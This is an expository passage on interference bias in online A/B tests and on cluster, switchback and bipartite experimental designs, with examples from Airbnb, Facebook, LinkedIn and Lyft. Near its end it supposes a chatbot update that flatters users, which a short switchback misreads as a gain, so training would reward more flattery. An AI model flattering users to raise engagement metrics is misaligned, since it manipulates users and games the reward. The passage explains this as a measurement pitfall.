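The defence can fail if a treatment helps at some levels of availability and hurts at others. For example, a ride-hailing company might lower prices when many drivers are free and raise them when few are. The paper gives a similar example with 100 listings, where control customers book half the time as long as any listing is free. Treated customers book about 60% of the time when at most one listing is taken, and 10% of the time otherwise. The true effect on bookings is zero, but the expected naive estimate is −0.9 percentage points, so a test with enough customers will almost certainly show a harmful effect.

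A small change to this example gives the naive estimate the wrong sign. If treated customers book 61% of the time in the emptiest market, the true effect becomes +0.6 percentage points, but the expected naive estimate is still negative, at about −0.25 points. Control customers keep more listings occupied during the test than would be occupied after a launch, so treated customers more often face the conditions in which they rarely book.

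Even for sign-consistent treatments, the paper recommends correcting the bias when the size of the effect matters, such as for a driver incentive that costs money or a price change that affects both bookings and revenue. Its results therefore do not conflict with the price experiments. A price increase lowers the chance of booking at every level of availability, so a naive test gets the direction of the change in bookings right but may get the direction of the change in profit wrong.

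### From a launch decision to continuous training

*When Does Interference Matter?* analyses single launch decisions, not repeated updates. Its defence probably extends to training in simple cases, though this is an inference. Suppose a company adjusts one setting, its reward is bookings alone, and each increase in the setting is sign-consistent. The naive slope then has the right sign at every step, so the steps go in the right direction. The bias makes them too large, but the company can compensate by making them smaller.

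The defence is weaker when the reward includes a trade-off, as profit does. A launch test may compare versions that differ so much that the true effect outweighs the bias. But an optimizer approaching the best setting moves to where the true slope is close to zero, and the price model shows that any bias remaining there will make it overshoot or stop short. Companies also tend to ignore launch results that are not statistically significant, which Johari, Page and Weintraub note would screen out some estimates with the wrong sign. A gradient method uses every estimate.

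Sign-consistency is also harder to assume for an AI model than for a checkout page. An update to a model can change thousands of behaviours at once, and some may help when a resource is plentiful and hurt when it is scarce. A company would have to check sign-consistency for each update, using data from the same mixed deployment.

Training has to rank behaviours as well as approve or reject them. Suppose a booking assistant can highlight either last-minute bargains or detailed descriptions. Compared with highlighting nothing, bargains add 1 booking per thousand users, but the naive estimate is 4 because most of the apparent gain comes at the expense of other users. Descriptions add 3, which matches the naive estimate. Both estimates have the right sign, so a launch test of either feature would lead to the right decision. But the probabilities of a policy's possible outputs must add up to 100%,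 so making one more likely makes others less likely. Training on the naive estimates would shift the assistant from descriptions to bargains, for an apparent gain of 1 booking per thousand users but an actual loss of 2.

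## Randomizing clusters instead of individuals

If interference comes from people in the other arm, a company can reduce it by putting people who affect each other in the same arm. Cluster randomization does this by assigning whole groups instead of individuals. On a social network, it has four steps:

1. Build a graph of who is likely to affect whom. Each user is a point, and a line joins two users who are friends or often interact.
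2. Divide the graph into clusters, with as many lines as possible inside clusters and as few as possible between them.
3. Flip a coin for each cluster and give all its members the same version.
4. Compare the average outcome per person in the two arms.

In *Network experimentation at scale*, Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe the system Facebook built for such tests. They point out that clusters also suit features people use together. If a feature works only when both people in a chat have it, and a random 1% of users get it, a treated user can use it with about one contact in a hundred. Assigning the feature by cluster gives treated users an experience much closer to that of the finished product.

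### How much spillover a clustering captures

In the linear model of the email assistant, with direct effect β and spillover γ, suppose a share w of each person's contacts belong to the same cluster as that person. A fair coin flip for each cluster splits the other contacts about evenly between the arms. On average, the treated share of a person's contacts is then w + (1 − w)/2 in the treatment arm and (1 − w)/2 in the control arm. The difference is w, so

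expected estimate = β + wγ

With the short-email assistant, β = 2 and γ = 3. If the share of contacts inside the cluster is w = 0.8, the estimate is 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 hours a week. The true effect is 5, and assigning people individually would give 2. For the padded-email assistant, β is still 2 but γ = −3, so the estimate is −0.4. This understates the true loss of 1 hour, but the sign is right, so the company would reject the assistant. With w = 0.5, the estimate would be +0.5. The estimate has the right sign only if more than two thirds of contacts are inside the cluster.

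Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) prove in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* that clustering never increases the bias in linear models where anyone's treatment can affect anyone else, provided none of the effects is negative. This holds whichever clusters the company uses. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) extend the proof in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* to cases where all the direct effects have one sign and all the spillovers have the opposite sign, as often happens when sellers compete.

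The guaranteed improvement can be small. If a company divided a million users into random clusters of 1,000, only about 0.1% of a person's contacts would be in the same cluster, and the estimate for the short-email assistant would be 2.003.

The guarantee also doesn't cover treatments with both helpful and harmful spillovers. Suppose a writing tool adds 1 post a week directly and 2 more through encouragement from friends, but competition with strangers for readers' attention removes 2. The true effect is 1 because the two spillovers cancel, so individual assignment happens to estimate it correctly. Clusters that contained all of a person's friends and almost none of the strangers would give an estimate of 3.

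*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) combines clustering with a stricter analysis. The analysis counts only people whose surroundings resemble a full launch, for example because all their contacts are in the same arm as they are. Very few people qualify when each person is randomized separately. With clusters, the chance of qualifying depends only on how many clusters a person and their contacts belong to. If a person and ten contacts belong to three clusters, and a coin flip assigns each cluster, the chance that all of them are treated is 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 2,048 under individual randomization. The analysis then applies Aronow and Samii's weights.

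Ugander and colleagues also calculate the best cluster size for a simple network, a ring in which everyone has two neighbours and responds equally to treatment. The best clusters contain three adjacent people, the same number as a neighbourhood (a person and their two neighbours). They reduce the variance of this estimator by 36% compared with individual assignment, whereas clusters of ten barely reduce it and clusters of 20 increase it by 63%. Smaller clusters do worse because they split up too many neighbourhoods, and larger ones because they leave too few independent random assignments.

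Real networks are less regular, but a similar result holds if the number of people within reach grows by no more than a fixed factor with each extra step. On such networks, the variance grows at most linearly with the number of contacts per person under Ugander and colleagues' clustering method, but can grow exponentially under individual assignment.

### The cost in precision

People in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, because they share friends, a language or a local economy. A cluster of 1,000 people therefore provides less information than 1,000 people assigned individually. For clusters of m people whose outcomes have correlation ρ with each other, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

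design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of a cluster's total. If each person's outcome has variance σ², the total's variance is the sum of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², which is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the outcomes were independent, it would be mσ².

With clusters of m = 1,000 users and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. A test on a million users is then only as precise as an individually randomized test on about 91,000, and its margin of error is 3.3 times as wide as it would be if the million users were randomized individually. Such a small correlation between any two users has this large an effect because each user shares a cluster with 999 others.

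Adding people to existing clusters soon stops helping. With 1,000 clusters and the same correlation (ρ = 0.01), the effective sample size can never exceed 1,000/0.01 = 100,000, however many users each cluster contains. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2020) gives the example of a platform that has 200 million customers in 100 countries and randomizes by country. It has at most 100 independent units. By the design-effect formula with the same ρ, its customers would provide about as much information as 10,000 people assigned individually.

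The same problem would arise in tests of AI assistants at work. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, randomizing whole firms would have kept most spillovers between colleagues within one arm but left only 66 units to compare.

Clustering is worth the added noise only if interference is strong enough. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 hours for an individual test of the email assistant and 0.33 hours for a cluster test with w = 0.8. For the short-email assistant, the cluster test is much better because its bias is 0.6 hours instead of 3. But if γ were only 0.2, the bias would be 0.04 hours in the cluster test and 0.2 hours in the individual test. The individual test would then be better, with a root-mean-square error (which combines bias and noise) of 0.22 hours, compared with 0.33 for the cluster test.

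Eckles and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated networks of 1,000 people, who each had about ten contacts and responded to what those contacts had done earlier. In a tightly knit network with fairly strong influence, clustering reduced the root-mean-square error by about 40%. Where influence was weak, clustering sometimes increased the error. They also tried counting only people who had at least three quarters of their contacts in their own arm. This reduced the bias further, but discarding the other people's data often added enough noise to outweigh that benefit.

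A company can improve the trade-off by choosing its clusters well. Karrer and colleagues judge a clustering by its purity, which is the share of the graph's lines that fall inside clusters, and by the smallest effect a test could reliably detect. They estimate that effect size by simulating tests in which neither arm gets a new version. On a graph with about 2 billion points and 90 billion lines, they compared an algorithm that makes clusters of nearly equal size, as some earlier researchers had recommended, with Louvain, which looks for natural communities and produces clusters of very different sizes. Louvain's clusters had much higher purity, and tests that used them were about as sensitive.

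Facebook also adjusts its estimates to account for how each cluster was doing before the test. In tests that assign geographical areas, this can reduce the standard error by more than 30%, about as much as doubling the number of areas would.

LinkedIn has used much smaller clusters, each made up of one person (the "ego") and that person's immediate connections. Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* that this design detects effects much better than traditional clustering and is easy enough to run dozens of times a year. However, it measures only how the treatment of a person's immediate connections affects that person.

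### Comparing two randomization schemes

A company can find out whether it needs clusters by running an individual test and a cluster test of the same change at the same time. Without interference, both tests have the same expected estimate. In the linear model, the expected estimate is β for the individual test and β + wγ for the cluster test, so a difference between them indicates spillover.

Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at LinkedIn in 2017. They randomized part of the network individually and part in clusters of equal size, then tested whether the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain. Holtz and colleagues call this design a meta-experiment and write that the LinkedIn results showed that clustering reduces interference bias.

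Holtz and colleagues then applied the design to Airbnb's guest fees. The experiment covered 2.6 million listings and ran from March 16 to 21, 2019. Treated listings had higher fees than usual, and control listings had lower ones. The researchers used records of which listings guests had viewed in the same search session to decide which listings compete with each other, and grouped similar listings into clusters of at most 1,000. They assigned 25% of the clusters to an individual test, with a coin flip for each listing, and 75% to a cluster test, with a coin flip for each cluster.

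Higher fees reduced bookings by an estimated 0.345 per listing in the individual test and 0.277 in the cluster test. Airbnb again scaled the booking figures by a constant. The difference of 0.068 is almost four times its standard error of 0.018. It is 19.76% of the individual estimate, plus or minus 9.06 percentage points, or about 11% to 29%. The published 19.76% replaces the 32.6% reported in Holtz's 2020 preprint.

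The two tests had almost the same standard error, 0.013 for individual assignment and 0.012 for clusters, although the cluster test had three times as many listings. Each listing in the cluster test therefore provided about 40% as much information as an individually assigned one, even after statistical adjustments.

Holtz and colleagues treat 19.76% as a lower bound because no clustering puts every pair of competing listings in the same cluster. Some guests in the cluster test still chose between treated and control listings, so its estimate probably overstates the loss too. In the linear model, the two tests differ by wγ, while the full bias is γ. If the clusters captured half of the competition (w = 0.5), the full bias would be 0.136 bookings, or 39% of the individual estimate. The bound has sampling error, so the true share could be below 19.76%.

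The results also varied in the directions theory predicts. Interference made up an estimated 29% of the individual estimate in areas with plenty of free listings and 12% where listings were scarce. It made up 26% where the clusters matched guests' searches well and 15% where they matched poorly. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Facebook found a larger discrepancy in a test of its job board. The treatment gave more prominence to jobs with few applicants, and one measure of success was the number of applications to jobs that had none. Once a treated user applied for such a job, a control user's later application to it didn't count, which made the control arm look worse. Karrer and colleagues estimated an increase in this measure of 71.8%, plus or minus 5.1 points, when they assigned users individually, and 49.7%, plus or minus 17.8, when they assigned whole commuting zones.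 The difference is only just statistically significant.

The cluster test also let Facebook measure the effect on employers. Employers in treated zones were 17% more likely to post another job, although the margin of error was 15.7 points. In the individual test, the same employer could receive applications from both arms, so there were no separate groups of treated and control employers to compare.

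In another Facebook test, individual assignment missed an effect almost entirely. The treatment replaced the row of emojis for replying to Stories, which are short-lived posts, with a button that opened the emojis. The table gives the estimated effects with 95% margins of error.

| Outcome | Individual assignment | Cluster assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies sent | −23.6% (±0.2) | −23.8% (±0.7) |
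| Emoji replies received | +0.7% (±2.4) | −6.4% (±0.9) |
| Text replies received | −0.1% (±0.3) | +2.0% (±0.6) |
| Creators who received any feedback | −0.2% (±0.1) | −1.2% (±0.2) |

Both tests measured the effect on replies sent, because the replies a viewer sends depend mainly on that viewer's own version. Replies received depend on the versions a creator's viewers have. With individual assignment, creators in both arms had a similar mix of viewers, so the arms hardly differed in replies received.

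Even the cluster test probably captured only part of the effect on creators. Every reply sent is also a reply received, so a full launch should reduce both by roughly the same percentage. But the cluster estimate for emoji replies received is only about a quarter of the estimate for replies sent. The clusters' purity was about 40%, so most of the graph's lines ran between clusters.

If the two schemes give similar results, interference may still be present, because the test may be too noisy to detect it. This happened in Holtz's second Airbnb experiment, on suggested prices. The estimated loss of bookings was significant under individual assignment but not under cluster assignment, and the difference between the two estimates was not significant. The change was milder than in the first experiment, and many hosts had to accept a suggested price before it took effect.

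The clusters may also fail to capture the spillover. If they were formed at random, the two estimates would agree no matter how large γ was. Clusters of friends would be little better at detecting interference through shared training data. Brennan and colleagues found signs of this kind of interference even between countries.

### Clusters that leak or go out of date

Companies rarely know the true graph of who affects whom, so they choose a substitute based on how they think the spillover happens. In the month before the Airbnb fee test, only about a fifth of hosts searched for listings in their own area, and a similar share looked at another local listing's page. Holtz and colleagues concluded that hosts probably weren't copying each other much, and that most interference came from guests comparing listings. Clusters built from guests' searches suit that kind of interference, and Airbnb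 already had the software to make them. Facebook also matched its clusters to the suspected spillover, using past interactions with Stories for one test and commuting zones for the other.

Influence can also spread beyond people who are directly connected in the graph. Eckles and colleagues consider people who respond to what their contacts did in the previous period. In the first period, only a person's own treatment matters. In the second, their contacts' treatment matters too, and in the third, so does the treatment of their contacts' contacts. A cluster that contains everyone who can affect a person in the first week of a test may therefore not contain everyone who can affect them in the fourth.

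The graph changes as users join, leave and make new connections. Facebook's system regenerates clusters regularly. Moving people between arms during a test would expose them to both versions, so Facebook has to stop all the tests that use a set of clusters before replacing it.

LinkedIn has measured how quickly clusters deteriorate. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* defines leakage as the share of a person's interactions with people in the opposite arm. Over 14 days, leakage rose from 15.3% to 18.8% with one method of clustering LinkedIn's job market, and from 6.7% to 8.5% with a newer method.

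Dropping the leakiest clusters did little to reduce leakage on LinkedIn's feed. Excluding creators with leakage above 20% removed 85% of the creators but reduced overall leakage only from 30.0% to 28.7%. The excluded creators' viewers still interacted with the remaining creators, often across arms. Creators with large audiences are especially likely to be excluded, so the result may not apply to them unless the company reweights the data.

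A company can instead correct for the leakage. In LinkedIn's tests, viewers get the new version and the company measures the effect on creators, who are affected only through their viewers. If 20% of interactions cross between arms, 80% of a treatment-arm creator's interactions are with treated viewers, and 20% of a control-arm creator's are. The difference between the arms is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the full effect, so LinkedIn divides the estimate by 0.6. This assumes that each additional treated viewer adds the same amount to the effect.

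When people also receive the treatment themselves, dividing the whole estimate by w would inflate the direct effect, which leakage doesn't reduce. Under the linear model, we can correct for leakage by combining the estimates from individual and cluster randomization. For the short-email assistant with w = 0.8, the individual estimate is 2 and the cluster estimate is 4.4. Dividing their difference by w gives γ = 2.4/0.8 = 3, and adding this to the individual estimate gives the true effect of 5. The division also magnifies the noise in the difference.

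The correction is only as accurate as the company's estimate of w. If the graph is out of date and the true value of w is 0.6, the cluster estimate is 3.8. A company that still divides by 0.8 gets 2 + 1.8/0.8 = 4.25 instead of 5. In a training loop, this shortfall would recur in every update until the company rebuilt its clusters.

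## Switching the whole system back and forth over time

In a cluster experiment, people in different clusters can still affect each other. A switchback avoids this by randomizing blocks of time instead of people, so the whole market is in the same arm at any one time. For example, a ride-hailing company testing a new matching algorithm could divide two weeks into four-hour blocks and flip a coin at the start of each block to decide whether the entire city gets the new algorithm or the old one. It would then compare the average outcome in treatment blocks with the average in control blocks.

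The method comes from farming. Researchers in the 1930s and 1940s switched the same dairy cows between diets so that differences between cows would not obscure the effect on milk yield. Digital platforms use it mainly because it puts everyone using the service at the same moment in the same arm. In the cabin example, the A/B test's estimate was roughly twice the true effect, but a switchback with long blocks would give an estimate close to it.

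The blocks have to be long because a customer who booked under one arm may still occupy the cabin when the other arm begins. This effect of an earlier assignment on later outcomes is called carryover. A switchback removes interference between simultaneous users but creates interference between periods.

### Carryover, block length and burn-in

Suppose a city has 100 rides an hour under the old algorithm and would settle at 117 under the new one. After a switch, the drivers are still where the previous algorithm left them, so the rate changes gradually, closing half of the remaining gap to its new level each hour. For simplicity, suppose the company switches algorithms every four hours and measures the rate at the end of each hour.

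The pattern soon repeats, with each treatment block starting at 101 rides an hour and each control block at 116.

| Hour of the block | Treatment | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 108 | 1 |
| 2 | 113 | 104 | 9 |
| 3 | 115 | 102 | 13 |
| 4 | 116 | 101 | 15 |
| Average | 113.25 | 103.75 | 9.5 |

The estimate is 9.5 rides an hour, or 56% of the true effect of 17. If the company discards the first two hours of each block, which statisticians call a burn-in period, the estimate rises to 115.5 − 101.5 = 14, or 82% of the true effect, but the company loses half of its data.

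The company could also use longer blocks, so the hours just after a switch make up less of the average. The table compares five alternating schedules for a two-week test.

| Block length | Burn-in | Share of true effect recovered | Blocks | Hours of data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | None | 56% | 84 | 336 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 82% | 84 | 168 |
| 8 hours | None | 75% | 42 | 336 |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 97% | 42 | 168 |
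| 12 hours | None | 83% | 28 | 336 |

Twelve-hour blocks without burn-in recover about as much of the effect as four-hour blocks with two hours of burn-in. The twelve-hour design keeps twice as many hours of data but has only a third as many blocks. The number of blocks often matters more for precision, because a storm or a concert can affect every hour of a block.

### How often to switch

The best block length depends on how long carryover lasts. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that carryover disappears after m periods. They use an outcome only if the market was in the same arm for that period and the m periods before it. They then weight the outcome by one divided by the probability of such a run. If m is correct and nobody reacts to future assignments, the estimate is right on average.

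More frequent switching gives more independent coin flips but fewer usable periods. Bojinov and colleagues look for the schedule that minimizes worst-case variance, assuming only that outcomes are bounded. If carryover lasts m periods and the length of the test is a multiple of m, the best schedule has a fair coin flip every m periods, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. With two hours of carryover, a two-week test has 166 coin flips, however many people take rides.

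Setting m too low does more harm than setting it too high. In one of their simulations, each treated period added 1 unit to its own outcome and 1 to each of the next two, so the true effect was 3 and the correct value of m was 2. With m set to 3, the estimate was still right on average, but its variance rose from 8.0 to 11.9. With m set to 1, the variance fell to 4.0, but the average estimate was only 2. A company that is unsure of m can run two experiments with different values. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the smaller value is too small.

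*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) later extended this approach to many units that switch separately, and *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) extended it to handle spillover and carryover together.

In the ride-hailing example, carryover never ends completely. A sixteenth of the gap remains after four hours and 1/256 after eight. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) study systems like this, where the effect of past assignments fades by at least a fixed proportion each period. They find that without burn-in, the error of a test of length T cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/∛T, even with the best block length. With burn-in, the error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√T. Halving the error would therefore take a test eight times as long without burn-in, but only a little over four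 times as long with it.

The faster rate requires the treatment effect to be about the same in the discarded hours as in the rest. If blocks always start at the beginning of rush hour, a two-hour burn-in removes every rush hour, when a matching algorithm may matter most. Hu and Wager propose a correction. When coin flips assign the arms, half of all blocks follow a block in the same arm. No switch occurs at the start of these blocks, so their early hours are usable. The corrected estimator keeps those hours and gives them about double weight to make up for the early hours it discards from the other blocks.

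In the example, replacing strict alternation with coin flips raises the recovered share of the effect from 56% to 77%, because fewer blocks begin with a switch. A two-hour burn-in raises it to 91%. The corrected estimator reaches 94% and uses about three quarters of the data instead of half.

Hu and Wager also ran 100 simulated experiments based on New York taxi records to compare two rules for offering riders a shared car. Each experiment had 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds. Discarding the first 800 seconds of each block reduced the bias from 2.64 to 0.56 and the mean squared error from 13.65 to 7.46. Discarding 1,600 seconds reduced the bias further, to 0.16, but the mean squared error rose to 8.26 because less data remained.

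An analyst who can record the full state of the market can instead estimate the later effects directly, as Farias and colleagues do with Differences-in-Q's. Burn-in doesn't require those records, but the company still needs a rough idea of how quickly carryover fades.

### Daily cycles and small samples

Alternating every four hours also puts each hour of the day in the same arm every day, because a day contains six blocks, an even number. The morning rush could then look like a treatment effect. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, shows that when outcomes follow a cycle that matches an alternating schedule, the error may never disappear, however long the test runs.

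Coin flips break the pattern, but they allow switches only at fixed times and sometimes leave one arm in place for many blocks. Hu proposes drawing the length of each run at random, with a low chance of switching until the carryover period ends and a higher chance afterward. If carryover lasts two hours, about 87% of runs in a simple version of the design last at least that long, and those runs continue for another 2.3 hours on average. The shorter runs provide no usable data but help keep the schedule irregular. For long tests, this design reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with flipping a coin every two hours.

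A switchback can record a huge number of outcomes and still have a small sample. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a fare test with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which has only 20 independent assignments. The usual formulas for statistical significance rely on large samples, so Liu and Zhong developed a test that is valid with few blocks:

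1. Before the experiment, the company groups neighbouring blocks into sections.
2. Afterwards, it keeps the sections in which every block happened to get the same arm, and discards the first m periods of each.
3. It recalculates the estimate many times, each time randomly reassigning whole sections to treatment or control.
4. If few of these estimates are as large as the real one, the company has evidence of an effect.

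With fair coin flips, the test needs at least five sections to reach significance at the 5% level. Four sections can be assigned in only 16 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 6%. Long carryover can make it hard to keep even five sections. Liu and Zhong consider a simulated test with 300,000 requests in 300 blocks. If carryover might last 5,000 requests, each section needs six blocks, and the company can keep a section only if all six get the same arm, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Of 50 sections, the company can expect to keep 1.56 on average, and the chance of keeping fewer than five is 98%.

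Companies that operate in several regions can get more assignments by switching each region separately, which combines clusters with switchbacks. But there may be few regions, and one may be much larger than the rest, as Paris and its surroundings are in France. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) proposes redrawing the assignment in each period until the two arms have similar recent outcomes. With many regions, no carryover and a strict rule for accepting an assignment, this reduces the variance by nearly 80% if those outcomes explain 80% of the variation in the next period's results.

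When carryover lasts one period, Zeng and colleagues compare only the regions that stayed in treatment with those that stayed in control. Their design puts a quarter of the regions in each of these groups. It assumes that regions don't affect each other, so it would not suit neighbouring zones that share drivers.

### Lyft's matching algorithm

In 2021, Lyft used switchbacks to test an algorithm that learned while it was running. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains that every few seconds, Lyft scores the possible pairs of waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. The new algorithm used reinforcement learning to improve the scores.

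It learned how much an available driver could expect to earn over the next few hours from each place and time. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the average value of that starting point is $225. Leaving out cancellations and the discount on later earnings, the score for a match is

score = fare + value of destination − value of current location

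Suppose a driver in a place worth $225 could take a $20 ride to an area worth $215 or a $15 ride to an area worth $230. The first ride scores 20 + 215 − 225 = 10 and the second scores 15 + 230 − 225 = 20, so the algorithm ranks the $15 ride higher. After each match, it raises its estimate of the starting location's value if the score was positive and lowers it if the score was negative. Time spent waiting also lowers the estimate.

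Lyft couldn't use an ordinary A/B test because the new algorithm would have improved the distribution of drivers for riders in both arms. Instead, it switched whole regions between the two arms over time. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the schedule with pairs of one-hour blocks. A coin flip decides the arm for the first hour of each pair, and the second hour gets the opposite arm. In the second week, every hour gets the opposite of its first-week arm, so both arms cover every hour of the week. Lyft discarded data from just before and just after each switch.

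One-hour blocks would have been far too short. The algorithm could move drivers to a busy area only by giving them rides that ended there, and most market measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, which was unusually long for the company. This left fewer blocks each week, so each test of a new version took much longer.

Over weeks of testing in most of its markets, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the gain in revenue at more than $30 million a year and adopted the algorithm everywhere in 2021. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

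Blocks of a few hours can measure how the algorithm moves drivers around a city, but not slower changes. If drivers earned more and decided to work more often, they would probably do so in both arms, so the comparison would miss that benefit.

### Customers who anticipate a switch

The standard analysis assumes that future assignments don't affect current outcomes. Bojinov and colleagues consider this assumption safe when the company controls the schedule, since a passenger doesn't know the next hour's price. But customers who learn that prices keep changing may wait for a lower one.

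Suppose a shop would sell 50 items a day at a permanent price of $10 and 54 at a permanent price of $9. The lower price would reduce daily revenue from $500 to $486. The shop tests the two prices on alternate days, and 10 of the 50 full-price customers wait for the next day's discount. Full-price days now bring in 40 × $10 = $400, and discount days bring in 64 × $9 = $576. The discount appears to gain $176 a day, but a permanent discount would lose $14 a day. Burn-in doesn't solve this problem, because customers start waiting before the switch.

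*Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) proves that when buyers wait for lower prices, a seller who tests only two prices cannot learn how demand responds to a small permanent change in the regular price, even if the test runs forever. With three prices, the seller can adjust for the waiting and estimate that response correctly.

Liu and Zhong's test for anticipation checks whether outcomes just before a block are related to the arm the block will receive. It can detect customers who have found out about a coming price change. It would miss customers who know only that discounts are common, because they are equally likely to wait whether or not the next block brings a discount.

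Similarly, if a company switched between a stronger and a weaker AI model, some users might save their hardest questions for the stronger one, and the two arms would then receive different questions.

### Learning models and users who remember

Hu and Wager's results do not cover systems where the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. A city's drivers may return to their usual positions within hours, but a model trained on live data keeps what it has learned, and users remember their past experiences with a product.

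A switchback doesn't remove symbiosis bias if the models in both arms train on the same log. The exploring recommender's data, for example, would improve predictions as much during control blocks as during treatment blocks, so the estimate would again be −1 when the true effect is +0.5. The company could save each arm's model and log at the end of a block and restore them when that arm returns. Each model would then learn from data covering only half the time, and the estimate would be −0.25, the same as in an A/B test with separate logs.

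The company cannot reset its users to an earlier state. Suppose their habits move half of the remaining distance to a new level each week, instead of each hour. A test that alternates every four hours would then recover only 0.2% of the effect on habits, or 0.6% with a two-hour burn-in.

This can reverse the sign of a reward. For example, a chatbot update might flatter users, who immediately send one extra message a day. Over the following weeks they come to trust the chatbot less, which eventually reduces their messages by three a day. The true effect is −2 messages a day, but the four-hour switchback would estimate about +0.99, and training on that estimate would encourage more flattery.

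To recover 82% of the effect on habits, the company would need four-week blocks with a two-week burn-in, and a year would contain only 13 such blocks. If the company released a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, each block would also cover more than 130 versions of the model.

Data from the experiment can show that carryover lasts longer than expected, but they cannot easily show that it has ended. Liu and Zhong's test checks whether a block's arm is related to outcomes more than m periods later. A significant result means carryover lasts longer than m periods, but a null result may only mean the test was too weak. In their simulations, the test was weaker when the effects appeared only after a long delay.

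## Bipartite and two-sided experiments

Bipartite experiments treat one kind of unit and measure outcomes on another, which avoids comparing units that compete with each other. Suppose an online shop discounts a random half of its products. As in listing randomization, the two halves compete for the same customers, so comparing their sales would overstate the benefit. Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Analysis of Bipartite Experiments under a Linear Exposure-Response Model*, suggest measuring buyers instead, because a buyer who switches from one product to another still makes the same number of purchases.

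The shop could also randomize buyers, but *Causal inference with bipartite designs* (Doudchenko, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that buyers may think it unfair if others get a different offer for the same item. LinkedIn's tests that treat viewers and measure creators are also bipartite.

### From exposure to the effect of a launch

The analysis starts with a weighted graph that records how strongly each treated unit can affect each measured unit. Suppose a buyer splits their attention among three sellers in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first and third sellers get the treatment, the buyer's exposure is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Exposure ranges from 0, when no sellers have the treatment, to 1, when all three do.

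Harshaw and colleagues assume that each buyer's outcome changes in a straight line with exposure:

Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is buyer i's exposure, αᵢ is what the buyer would spend if no seller had the treatment, and βᵢ is how much that spending would change if every seller had it. The global treatment effect is therefore the average of βᵢ over all buyers.

If all buyers were alike, comparing their spending at two exposure levels would be enough to find the effect of treating every seller. Suppose buyers with an exposure of 0.7 spend $57 on average and those with an exposure of 0.3 spend $53. Spending rises by $4 when exposure rises by 0.4, so treating every seller would add $10 per buyer.

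Real buyers differ, and the company sees each of them at only one exposure. Harshaw and colleagues' estimator allows every buyer to have a different α and β:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])/Var(xᵢ)

E[xᵢ] and Var(xᵢ) are the mean and variance of the buyer's exposure over all possible random assignments. The company can calculate both from the graph before the test. On average, αᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) is zero and βᵢxᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) is βᵢVar(xᵢ). Dividing by Var(xᵢ) leaves βᵢ, so the estimate is right on average.

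If a fair coin flip assigns each seller, the exposure of the buyer in the example has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.095. If this buyer spends 50 + 10x dollars at exposure x, an exposure of 0.7 contributes 57 × 0.2/0.095 = $120 to the average. Across the eight possible assignments, the contribution ranges from −$263 to $316 and averages exactly $10.

Most of this noise comes from multiplying the buyer's whole spending, not just the part that varies with exposure. Subtracting an amount fixed in advance, such as last month's average spending, does not change the expected value. With $55 subtracted, the contributions range from $0 to $26.

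The estimator needs a graph that is correct and fairly sparse. If every buyer divided their attention among the sellers in the same way, all buyers would have the same exposure, and the estimator would have no differences in exposure to compare. The model also assumes that a buyer's outcome doesn't depend on other buyers' exposures. This assumption could fail if buyers compete for scarce stock.

### Spreading out the exposures

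Assigning each seller by an independent coin flip gives most buyers an exposure near 0.5. If a buyer splits their attention equally among 100 sellers, the chance of an exposure between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 96%. The company then has to predict what happens at exposures of 0 and 1 from data that cover only a narrow range.

Assigning sellers in clusters widens the range of a buyer's exposure. If the 100 sellers form four equal clusters, the buyer's exposure can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and its variance is 25 times as large. But if the company put all sellers in one cluster, all buyers would have the same exposure, either 0 or 1. A good clustering therefore makes each buyer's exposure vary widely while keeping different buyers' exposures as unrelated as possible.

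Harshaw and colleagues' method, Exposure-Design, chooses clusters to maximize the total variance of the exposures minus φ times the total covariance between different buyers' exposures, where φ sets the size of the penalty. It starts with each seller in its own cluster, then repeatedly moves a seller into the cluster of another seller that shares its buyers, if the move improves the score and doesn't make the cluster too large.

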